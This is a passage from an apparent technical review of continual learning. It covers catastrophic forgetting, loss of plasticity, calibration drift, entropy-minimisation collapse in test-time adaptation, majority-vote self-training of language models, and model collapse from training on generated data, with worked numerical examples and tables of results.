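Here θ*_k is the value of weight k after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_k, the weight's Fisher information, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the outputs with respect to that weight. It is large for weights that strongly affect the old predictions, so changing those weights adds a larger penalty.

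The method does poorly on the two-weight model. The old output depends equally on both weights, so F is 1 for each (assuming noise of variance 1). With λ = 1, training settles at (0.5,1), which is wrong by 0.5 on both cases. The old case only requires the weights to add up to 2, but the method penalises changes to each weight separately. A full Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights, would penalise only changes in the sum and lead to (0,2), but it is far too large to compute for a modern network. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that even the simpler version needs extra gradient calculations or stored values for each weight, which makes it hard to use in large distributed training runs.

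Work on language models now often protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's predictions on its earlier data. The obvious remedy is replay, which means training on that data again, but a developer may not have it. Language models can generate similar text to use instead. Marek and colleagues penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and updated models' predictions on such text.

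They trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better on mathematical text but worse on general text. The penalty caused the least forgetting of the methods they compared, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that train while the original weights stay fixed, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

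The method also worked on a chat model. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced text like its pretraining data. With the KL penalty applied to this text, the model learned the hardware language Verilog from about 200,000 examples, and its scores on three knowledge tests barely fell. The penalty worked equally well when applied to another model's training data instead. But ordinary next-word training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model then had to learn a third kind of text.

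Replay doesn't add capacity to a model. The two-weight model can fit two independent cases exactly, but usually not three. Marek and colleagues compared two language models with 6 million weights each, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on about 17,000. The first could learn more Spanish without losing English. The second was nearly full, so changing the strength of the penalty only traded one language against the other. This matters for continuous updating because small models trained for a long time are cheap to run, and so attractive to deploy.

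### Erased or only hard to reach

A model that stops answering a question correctly may still store the answer. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many drops in performance reflect a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task. They call this spurious forgetting. In their experiments on synthetic data, the first few training steps on a new task caused much of the drop in performance. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially improved performance in four continual-learning settings.

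Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, built a case where seemingly forgotten knowledge must have survived. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about two groups of invented people. Group A's answers, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. The model then trained only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. No fact about group A had reappeared, so the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the network. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly without first collapsing.

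A fact can disappear from a model's answers and then return. Suppose the model gives Boston a score of 5 and Denver a score of 3 as the home town of someone in group A, while Leeds, from the other half of the answers, scores 2. If training on the new people adds 4 to every answer in that half, whoever the question is about, Leeds now scores highest, with 6. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the stored fact is intact, and subtracting the common 4 would restore the correct answer. When Palit and colleagues did the equivalent in their transformer by subtracting the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared entirely and only the slow decline remained.

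Normalisation layers keep the overall size of the internal representation fixed, so the larger the common shift grows, the less room remains for the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the network has learned the new people's individual facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so training undoes it.

Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. After training on random facts about invented people, its old knowledge again collapsed, recovered and then eroded. After training on real products and their manufacturers, the old knowledge never recovered on its own. A product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift remained useful and persisted during training. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did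 nothing. The explanation for why the old knowledge didn't recover on its own is less certain than the result of this repair, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

Much longer training eventually damages the stored knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, six in their main example. They fine-tuned the model on text that omitted three of the six. The omitted expansions' share of the model's output quickly fell from half to nearly zero. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the input, the model kept treating it as equivalent to a retained one for orders of magnitude more training steps. After that, the internal representations of the two separated, and the predictions that relied on those representations got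 worse.

Suppressing the behaviour took a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the representation took a number proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make suppression take about ten times as many steps and losing the representation about a hundred times as many. The representation is lost because of noise in the updates, which accumulates long after the behaviour has changed. Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between the two timescales in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

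Both sides of the dispute therefore have evidence, but for different stages of training. Brief fine-tuning can hide knowledge that a few old examples or a small edit to the weights would recover. A system that never stops updating also accumulates the slower damage, and it has to relearn the knowledge lost that way. Testing only the system's answers can't show whether knowledge is hidden or lost.

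### Storing new material in a separate memory

Another approach is to leave the main network unchanged and store new knowledge elsewhere. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tried this on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion weights in its main network and 51 billion more in a lookup table. The last two or three tokens of the input determine which rows of the table the model reads. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami and Navajo, with 5,000 examples for each.

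One version changed only the table, a second kept training one shared adapter, and a third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the main weights. Wu measured representation drift, the change in the network's internal representation of the same input, on general mathematics and code. The last column shows how much the loss on each language rose after the model had learned it, averaged over the six languages that were followed by more training.

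| Where updates went | Drift on mathematics | Drift on code | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26% | 15% | 0.305 |
| One shared adapter | 97% | 39% | 0.300 |
| New adapter for each language, then merged | 64% | 35% | 0.157 |

With the table, drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed at about that level, but with the adapters it was much larger by the end. The table protected the original model because general text rarely uses the rows that the new languages changed. It did not protect the languages learned since, because they share some rows with one another.

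Large drift isn't necessarily harmful. The shared adapter moved the representations of mathematics the most, yet the model's loss on the reference solutions fell. Forgetting of a language followed the drift on that language's own inputs much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The gaps between the methods are only approximate, because Wu ran each version once and the adapters had far more trainable weights than the table rows used for any one language.

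### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. These answers are called on-policy because they come from the current version of the model. The coding tools that retrain on live use every few hours also use reinforcement learning, so its effect on older skills matters in practice.

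In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and then tested them on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning repeatedly improved performance on the target task but worsened it on the others. Reinforcement learning produced similar or larger gains in most comparisons, with little loss on the other tasks.

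Many reinforcement-learning methods penalize moving away from the original model, but removing this penalty had little effect on forgetting except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. The source of the training answers mattered more. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, but forgetting fell sharply when Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data.

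In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer the explanation that a task often has many correct solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to reach one close to its starting behaviour. They tested this by training a small network to label images of digits, where any even digit was a correct label for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in language models.

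Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labelling was closest to the original network's behaviour and used it for supervised training. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which shows that supervised learning can retain old skills if its target answers are chosen well.

But small changes on the new task don't guarantee small changes elsewhere. In the two-weight model, the weights (0,1) and (0,2) give the same output for the new input (1,0), so measuring that output can't show which pair still gets the old case right. Luo, Wang and colleagues make the same objection to using KL divergence on the new task as a general measure of forgetting. It works only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

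They also argue that earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably seen similar material. Their own test used five image-and-text tasks released in 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The results below show the accuracy, in percent, of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Loss |
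|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, as in the earlier studies, but it still lost 11 to 14 points. The most successful method is similar to elastic weight consolidation but needs less computation because it doesn't calculate the weights' Fisher information. Instead, after each task, it identifies the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them.

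### Whether the field chose the wrong problem

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that research on continual learning spent too long on interference. Much of that research trained small networks from scratch on long sequences of tasks. Language models go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage destroyed what the model learned in the previous one. Wider networks also tend to have gradients that are closer to perpendicular between tasks, which makes g_old · g_new small. Lampinen thinks the harder problem is positive transfer, where earlier learning speeds up later learning and new learning improves older skills, as happens with a mathematician who has studied hundreds of concepts.

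Marek and colleagues also found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. But pretraining doesn't make a model safe to update without protection. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on four branches of competition mathematics in turn. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems, which were not part of this training, fell from 63.0% to 7.6%. For a Llama model of the same size, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 46.4%.

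The success of ordinary training pipelines is also limited evidence about continuous updating, because a developer runs only a few stages, can mix old data into each one, and tests the result before release. A system that retrains every hour goes through thousands of updates with much less checking. The experiments are consistent with Lampinen's claim that scale and pretraining have reduced interference without eliminating it. They give less support to treating interference as a secondary problem for systems that update without replay or a penalty.

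### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new material, which is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units to random weights.

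Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After every cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

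At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but every model eventually became slower at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. The researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser for each language, so the change must have been in the weights themselves, rather than in a shrinking update rate as with the Kalman filter.

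The start of the decline followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before its learning begins to slow. Doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8. If the law holds far beyond the tested sizes, learning would begin to slow after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with 1 billion weights, and after about 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. An earlier study by Jacob Springer and colleagues gives some support, finding that 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, with no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-weight models at 2 trillion.

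Abrupt switches between tasks may speed up loss of plasticity, but they aren't necessary for it. Some researchers suspect that the loss is an artefact of such switches, a possibility Lampinen also raises, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. These models also became slower learners, though one with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall below its initial learning speed, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

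The changes were small at these model sizes. Before its decline began, the largest model had improved on its first Vietnamese test by only a little over 1.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decline eventually begins than that it matters in practice. The cause is also unclear. Larger weights, inactive units and attention heads that focus on almost everything or almost nothing all became more common in some of the models, but none of these changes consistently coincided with the start of the decline.

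Stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights toward zero, can help a model keep learning but can also make it forget faster. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work in which it preserved the ability to learn. But in the artificial-language experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues, it made the model lose its old representations sooner.

### When the old answers have become wrong

Most of these experiments score a model on whether it still gives its old answers. Such scores can mislead even when the old answers are still right. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by attaching a familiar general procedure to each new problem, such as isolating the variable, solving for it and checking the result. They define forgetting as the drop from a model's best accuracy on a branch of mathematics to its final accuracy. On the Qwen model, the procedures cut forgetting from 42.4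 points to 7.1. But adding the drop back to the final scores gives an average peak of about 64% with ordinary training and only about 36% with the procedures, so much of the reduction came from the lower peak. Final accuracy across the four branches was higher with the procedures, at 25.1% against 20.0%, but the model had scored 26.3% before any of this training.

The scores become misleading when the world changes. Suppose the correct answer to the old case in the two-weight model is now 1 instead of 2. The weights (0,1), which looked like forgetting, are now right on both cases, while (0,2) is wrong on the old one. A retention test that uses the old answer still scores (0,2) higher. Replay has the same weakness. A model that learned the name of a former prime minister will tend to reproduce it in its self-generated text, and a penalty on changed predictions then works against the correction.

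In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) point out that training a model to do well on everything it has seen assumes that the future will resemble the past. They compare a learner that keeps training on all past data with one that starts again at each change. The learner that starts again makes many mistakes initially, but the one that keeps old data may remain slightly wrong for as long as the new conditions last. Suppose starting again causes 30 extra errors in total, while outdated data causes half an extra error a day. Keeping the old data then leads to fewer errors only if conditions last less than 60 days. The researchers call this threshold the critical task duration. In their experiments, when conditions drifted steadily, a learner trained on a window of recent data outperformed both of these learners.

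Old data is still valuable where the old cases remain in use, as with the older products at Bosch, but it is hard to decide which examples are out of date. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that replay stored examples while the appearance of some classes changes, as when kittens grow into cats. Its method compares the classifier's uncertainty on recent images of a class with its earlier uncertainty. If the two differ enough, the method replaces the stored examples of that class with a small number of newly labelled ones.

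Across four sets of images, this matched the accuracy of retraining on the full changed data while using far fewer labels and much less computation. The correct label for each image stayed the same in these tests. Changes like the one in the two-weight model, where the correct answer for the same input changes, are harder to detect this way because the classifier can assign the old answer as much confidence as before.

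## Controlled experiments on models that learn from their own predictions

A network can become overconfident even when every update uses correct labels. Without labels, the network has to learn from its own predictions, so an early mistake can become training data for later updates.

### Confidence after updates with correct labels

Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, trained networks on groups of classes in sequence and measured the expected calibration error at the end. In one test, the network learned 100 kinds of object, ten at a time:

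| Training | Accuracy on all 100 classes | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 64% | 15 |
| In sequence, with replay | 40% | 38 |
| In sequence, without protection | 8% | 72 |

If nearly all of the last figure is overconfidence, the unprotected network was right 8% of the time but about 80% confident on average.

This happens partly because the network favours recent classes, which *Gradual Divergence for Seamless Adaptation* (2024) calls task recency bias. When Li and colleagues taught a network the ten digits two at a time, its final accuracy was 20%, about what it would get by recognising only the last pair. Its calibration error was 70 points, so it was usually confident when it mistook an old digit for a new one.

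Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all of a network's scores by one number to make its probabilities less extreme. Yun, Choi and Han (2026) found in *MT-CC* that one number is not enough, because after ten tasks the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger for older classes. Overconfidence also increased the more the network favored its first choice over its second, but not in a network trained on all classes together.

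Li and colleagues reduced the problem by calibrating on stored examples of earlier classes as well as new ones. In the 100-class test, the best version of this method lowered the unprotected network's calibration error from 72 points to 22. But in the network that already used replay, the version with the lowest calibration error (15 points) also cut accuracy from 40% to 15%.

In language models, too, confidence can become unreliable while accuracy barely changes. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) used conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. In their most pronounced case, fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks reduced the share of sets containing the right answer from 0.92 to 0.61, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports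 that calibration broke down completely when a model answered chemistry questions after learning tool use by self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs.

### How entropy minimisation works

In test-time adaptation, a model has to adjust to fog, a new scanner or a dirty lens without any labels. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that most methods build on entropy minimisation. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction, from zero when one class has all the probability to its maximum when every class is equally likely. The rationale for minimising it, as *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that models tend to be more accurate when they are more confident, so making them more confident on new inputs might make them more accurate too. Tent, which popularised the idea in 2021, adjusts only the scale and shift weights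 of the network's normalisation layers.

Suppose a model chooses between two classes. It computes a score z, and the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and its gradient with respect to the score is

dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves the score against the gradient, so a positive score rises and a negative score falls. The correct class does not appear in the formula. In ordinary training the gradient is p − y, where y is 1 if the first class is correct and 0 otherwise.

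For example, suppose the first class is correct but the score is −0.5, which gives it a probability of 38%. With a learning rate of 1, a labelled step raises the score to 0.12 and corrects the prediction. From the same starting score, an entropy step lowers it to −0.62, and a step on a hard pseudo-label, which treats the predicted class as certain, lowers it to −0.88. Researchers use the term confirmation bias when a model reinforces its own errors in this way.

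A step on one isolated score never changes the predicted class, but predictions can change when inputs share weights. Suppose the only adjustable weight is a shift added to every score, and three inputs have scores of 1, 1 and −1. The gradients from the first two inputs raise the shift and the gradient from the third lowers it, so overall it rises. With a learning rate of 1 and the gradient averaged over the inputs, the third score crosses zero on the 11th step, and the model then puts all three inputs in the same class.

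In this small model, entropy minimisation can be unstable even when each class has the same number of inputs. If two inputs score 1 and −1, a small accidental shift grows with each step, but if they score 2 and −2, it shrinks. The model becomes stable once the classes are far enough apart. The threshold is a score of about 1.54 (82% confidence), where the push is strongest.

Larger networks have the same easy ways to reduce entropy. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two: making all scores larger, and moving every prediction toward one dominant class. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier adapting to simulated snow. Its uncertainty fell quickly, but its accuracy improved only briefly and then dropped, until the classifier gave nearly all the probability to one class.

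### How one class takes over

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, investigated why the same method helps under some conditions and fails under others. They compared the classes a network predicted before and after adaptation, using images held back from the adaptation itself. Two of their cases were stable and two collapsed:

| New conditions | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
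|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Tissue images, hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs with moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs in severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The networks that collapsed had a strong bias before their first update. At hospital 5, the classifier predicted so few tumours that it must have been missing at least 70% of them. Adaptation then removed the remaining tumour predictions. At hospital 4, where the initial bias was smaller, the same procedure brought the predicted share of tumours closer to the true share.

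Nielen and colleagues explain this through the network's internal representations. After training, images of the same class form a cluster, and the final layer draws boundaries between clusters. A different scanner or staining procedure can move part of the tumour cluster over the boundary and into the normal cluster. Entropy minimisation changes the representations but not the boundary, so it tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side. This increases the bias, and the next update starts from a worse position. Nielen and colleagues also suggest that fog may make many photographs resemble geysers, but only as a plausible explanation.

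The researchers tested this explanation by changing how much each image counts in the update. Their method divides an image's entropy loss by the recent share of predictions in its predicted class, so every class has about the same total influence. At hospital 5, an image classified as a tumour would initially count 5.7 times as much as one classified as normal. The method prevented collapse for every pair of hospitals, and average accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 87.4% without adaptation. Because the method changes only the influence of each predicted class, its success is good evidence that the initial bias drives the collapse.

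Ordinary entropy minimisation averaged 87.9% accuracy on the same pairs, slightly better than no adaptation, so it would have looked safe from the average alone. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

The correction assumes that classes should have roughly equal influence, which can be wrong when one class really is more common for a while. In a test where images arrived in long runs of the same class, the default version reached 42.2% accuracy with one type of network, compared with 53.0% for ordinary entropy minimisation. Estimating the class shares over a longer period raised the corrected method's accuracy to 56.2%, but designers would have to know that they needed the longer period.

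### Long runs and resets

A method can look stable in a short test and still fail later. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as long as the usual one. Simulated fog, noise, blur and other corruptions gradually replace one another while the overall difficulty stays constant. Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed if it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. These are some of their results, as average accuracy:

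| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| ETA (entropy minimisation with filtered inputs) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ETA with periodic resets (RDumb) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The method in the second row recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch but does not train on predictions, and it never collapsed. So adapting to new inputs does not by itself cause collapse. ETA, which skips uncertain or repetitive inputs, did collapse, but a developer who tested it only on the older, shorter benchmark would have missed this, because it reached 43.8% there, far above the unadapted network's 18.0%.

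RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. This works because ETA learns fast. In tests on separate corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. A reset therefore removes the accumulated errors and requires a short period of relearning.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects to the fixed schedule because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the best interval probably differs from case to case. Resets also depend on having enough images in each batch. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) reports that when a model adapts to one image at a time, RDumb spends much of its time in an unreliable state and occasionally collapses.

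Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model only when its predictions become concentrated in fewer classes than their running average suggests. They start with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first, and reset more layers when the concentration is worse. On the hard version of Press and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the accuracy of ROID, one of the stronger adaptation methods, from 12.5% to 22.2%, while fixed resets raised it to 15.4%. When Lim and colleagues made the length of each corruption unpredictable, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, but their method still improved it.

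Other repairs failed in some of the same tests. Zhang and colleagues designed COME to let a model assign some probability to "I do not know" instead of forcing all of it onto the known classes, and they found it stable in their own experiments. But when Lim and colleagues added it to ROID, accuracy fell to about 0.1% at every difficulty level, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Another method, REM, did very well with a vision transformer on the easy and medium versions but scored 11.0% on the hard one, below the unadapted network's 14.8%.

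The same repair can also produce different results in different laboratories. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights, scored 8.7% on the hard benchmark in Press and colleagues' tests and 0.8% in Lim and colleagues' reproduction. A good result for one implementation is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay stable elsewhere.

### Language models that train on a majority vote

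Test-time reinforcement learning applies the same idea to reasoning problems. A language model generates many answers to a question, often 64, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards the responses that match it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 10%. With 16 samples, the right answer wins the vote about 34% of the time, with ties broken at random. This falls to about 20% with 64 samples and about 4.5% with 256. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

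If each round of training multiplies the winning answer's share by 1.2 and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, ten wins for the wrong answer raise its share from 50% to 86% and reduce the right answer's share from 40% to 11%. Chance matters most at the start. If the right answer happened to win the first two votes, it would take the lead and later votes would tend to reinforce it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error mathematically. Bias in the majority means that the model's most likely answer is wrong. Sampling noise means that a limited number of samples happens to pick a different answer from the model's most likely one. For a question with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability ρ and generates m samples, the probability of an error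 from sampling noise is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This falls exponentially as m grows, but the bias does not change. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias in the majority generally can't be identified without outside information, because a wrong answer with strong support looks exactly like a right one. Their training method therefore deals only with sampling noise, by making more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

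Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty across three sets of mathematics questions. Training on votes raised one small mathematics model's accuracy from 26% to 95% on the easiest level of a standard test, but only from 22% to 47% on the hardest. The model's starting accuracy was similar on both levels, so it did not by itself predict how much the model would gain.

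Reward accuracy can be high even when the pseudo-label, the most common answer, is wrong. Suppose four of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and the other 27 each give a different wrong answer. Training wrongly rewards the four and wrongly withholds a reward from the right one, but it correctly withholds rewards from the other 27, so reward accuracy is 84%. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of one training run in which reward accuracy stayed around 94%, while rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining errors in the final stage.

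### When right answers disappear

Overall accuracy often rises during this kind of training, so a developer may not notice that a model is getting worse on some questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked the accuracy of three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on individual problems. The models solved 44.5% of the problems before training and continued to solve them. Their accuracy fell on another 21.6%, and they learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before.

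The last two figures are not an even comparison, because going from sometimes solving a problem to always solving it is an improvement but does not count as newly learning it. The damage also varied greatly between models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights got worse at 53.8%, while a Qwen model with 4 billion, which solved most of the problems reliably at the start, got worse at 0.8%.

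On the problems that got worse or were never solved, right answers often won the vote early in training. For the Llama model, they won about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the final third of training. Lin and colleagues call the period before this happens the extinction window, because problems rarely recovered afterwards. Once a model almost never generates the right answer, training can rarely reward it.

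In these experiments, the flip rate served as a warning sign that requires no labels. The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls as one of them takes over, before overall accuracy visibly drops. The Llama model got 41.1% of its responses right while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it had fallen. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model is wrong.

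Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to weaken rewards on unstable problems, give small rewards to minority answers, and skip many updates on problems where a disputed answer had become dominant. For the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method worked best when a model's starting accuracy was between 30% and 70%. Below that range there were few right answers to protect, and above it there was little danger of losing them.

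Shen and colleagues' results show another problem with self-training. A Llama model with 8 billion weights improved from 12% to 49% on a set of competition problems by training on its own votes. But even with 32 attempts at each problem, it solved only 50% of them, and it kept repeating the same wrong answers on about half of the problems. The same model trained with rewards based on the true answers reached 88% on a single attempt and 95% with 32.

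### When self-training helps

Self-training works when the model's most common answer is usually right. If the shares in the earlier example were reversed, with 50% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one, the right answer would win the vote about 80% of the time with 64 samples and about 95% of the time with 256. Even a right answer with a 20% share will usually win if the other responses are scattered among many different mistakes, so the danger comes from errors that the model makes consistently.

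The gains can be large under these conditions. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights went from 50% to 88% on the standard mathematics test and from 0% to 36% on a harder competition. Image classifiers improve for a similar reason when conditions change only mildly and the clusters remain separate, as at hospital 4. Adapting for short periods and then resetting also captures much of the benefit before errors accumulate.

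Outside evidence can extend these conditions. Liao and colleagues had a second language model turn each solution into a short program and run it, then gave extra votes to answers that matched the result. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are right and 50 share the same wrong answer. If half of the right responses pass the check and count double, the right answer has 60 votes and wins. But if half of the 50 matching wrong responses also pass, the wrong answer has 75 votes and still wins. The check therefore has to make different mistakes from the model. In the experiments, the check raised the Qwen model's score on the harder competition from 36% to 40%.

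A limited number of labels can serve the same purpose. Shen and colleagues used labelled problems to train a separate model to recognise when the most common answer was wrong and when a less common one was right, then applied it unchanged to new problems. This improved final accuracy in all nine of their comparisons, though sometimes by only about one percentage point. When the separate model rejected the leading answers without finding a better one, the main model received no useful reward for that problem and could remain wrong.

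### Repeated training on generated data

Models can also deteriorate if each new one learns only from samples generated by the previous one, because random gaps in the samples accumulate. This can happen even without any tendency to favour the most likely answer. Researchers call this model collapse too, although it has a different cause from collapse under entropy minimisation.

In the simplest example, each round draws 100 values from a normal distribution and uses their mean and variance to define the next distribution. A sample's variance around its own mean is on average 1% smaller than the variance of the distribution it came from, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard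 deviation. Rare values disappear first, and once they are missing from the samples, later rounds have no information for restoring them.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models became worse over several generations when each was trained on text generated by the previous one. The models deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation.

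Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that it is unrealistic to assume all the old data is replaced, because developers usually add generated text to their existing real data. In the linear regression model they analysed, error kept growing if each generation replaced the data but stayed below a fixed limit if the data accumulated. They found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models.

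The normal distribution example shows why real data helps so much. If every round uses the original 100 values and 100 generated ones, the expected variance settles at about 99.7% of the variance in the original values, however many rounds follow. Even using ten new real values and 90 generated ones each round keeps it at about 95% of the true variance. In both cases, every round includes information about the original distribution, which pulls the estimate back when it drifts.

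This protection depends on being able to tell real data from generated data and, as with replay, on the old data still being correct.

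## Controlled experiments on language models that hold on to a wrong reading

A language model's own output can mislead it even when its weights never change, because each reply depends on the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. An early guess then works much like a pseudo-label. If the guess is wrong, software that saves notes for later tasks can carry the error from one conversation to the next.

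### How a guess becomes part of the input

A chatbot produces each reply one token at a time, and the probability of every token depends on the whole context. If u stands for a user's message and a for a reply, the third reply comes from the distribution

P(a₃ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

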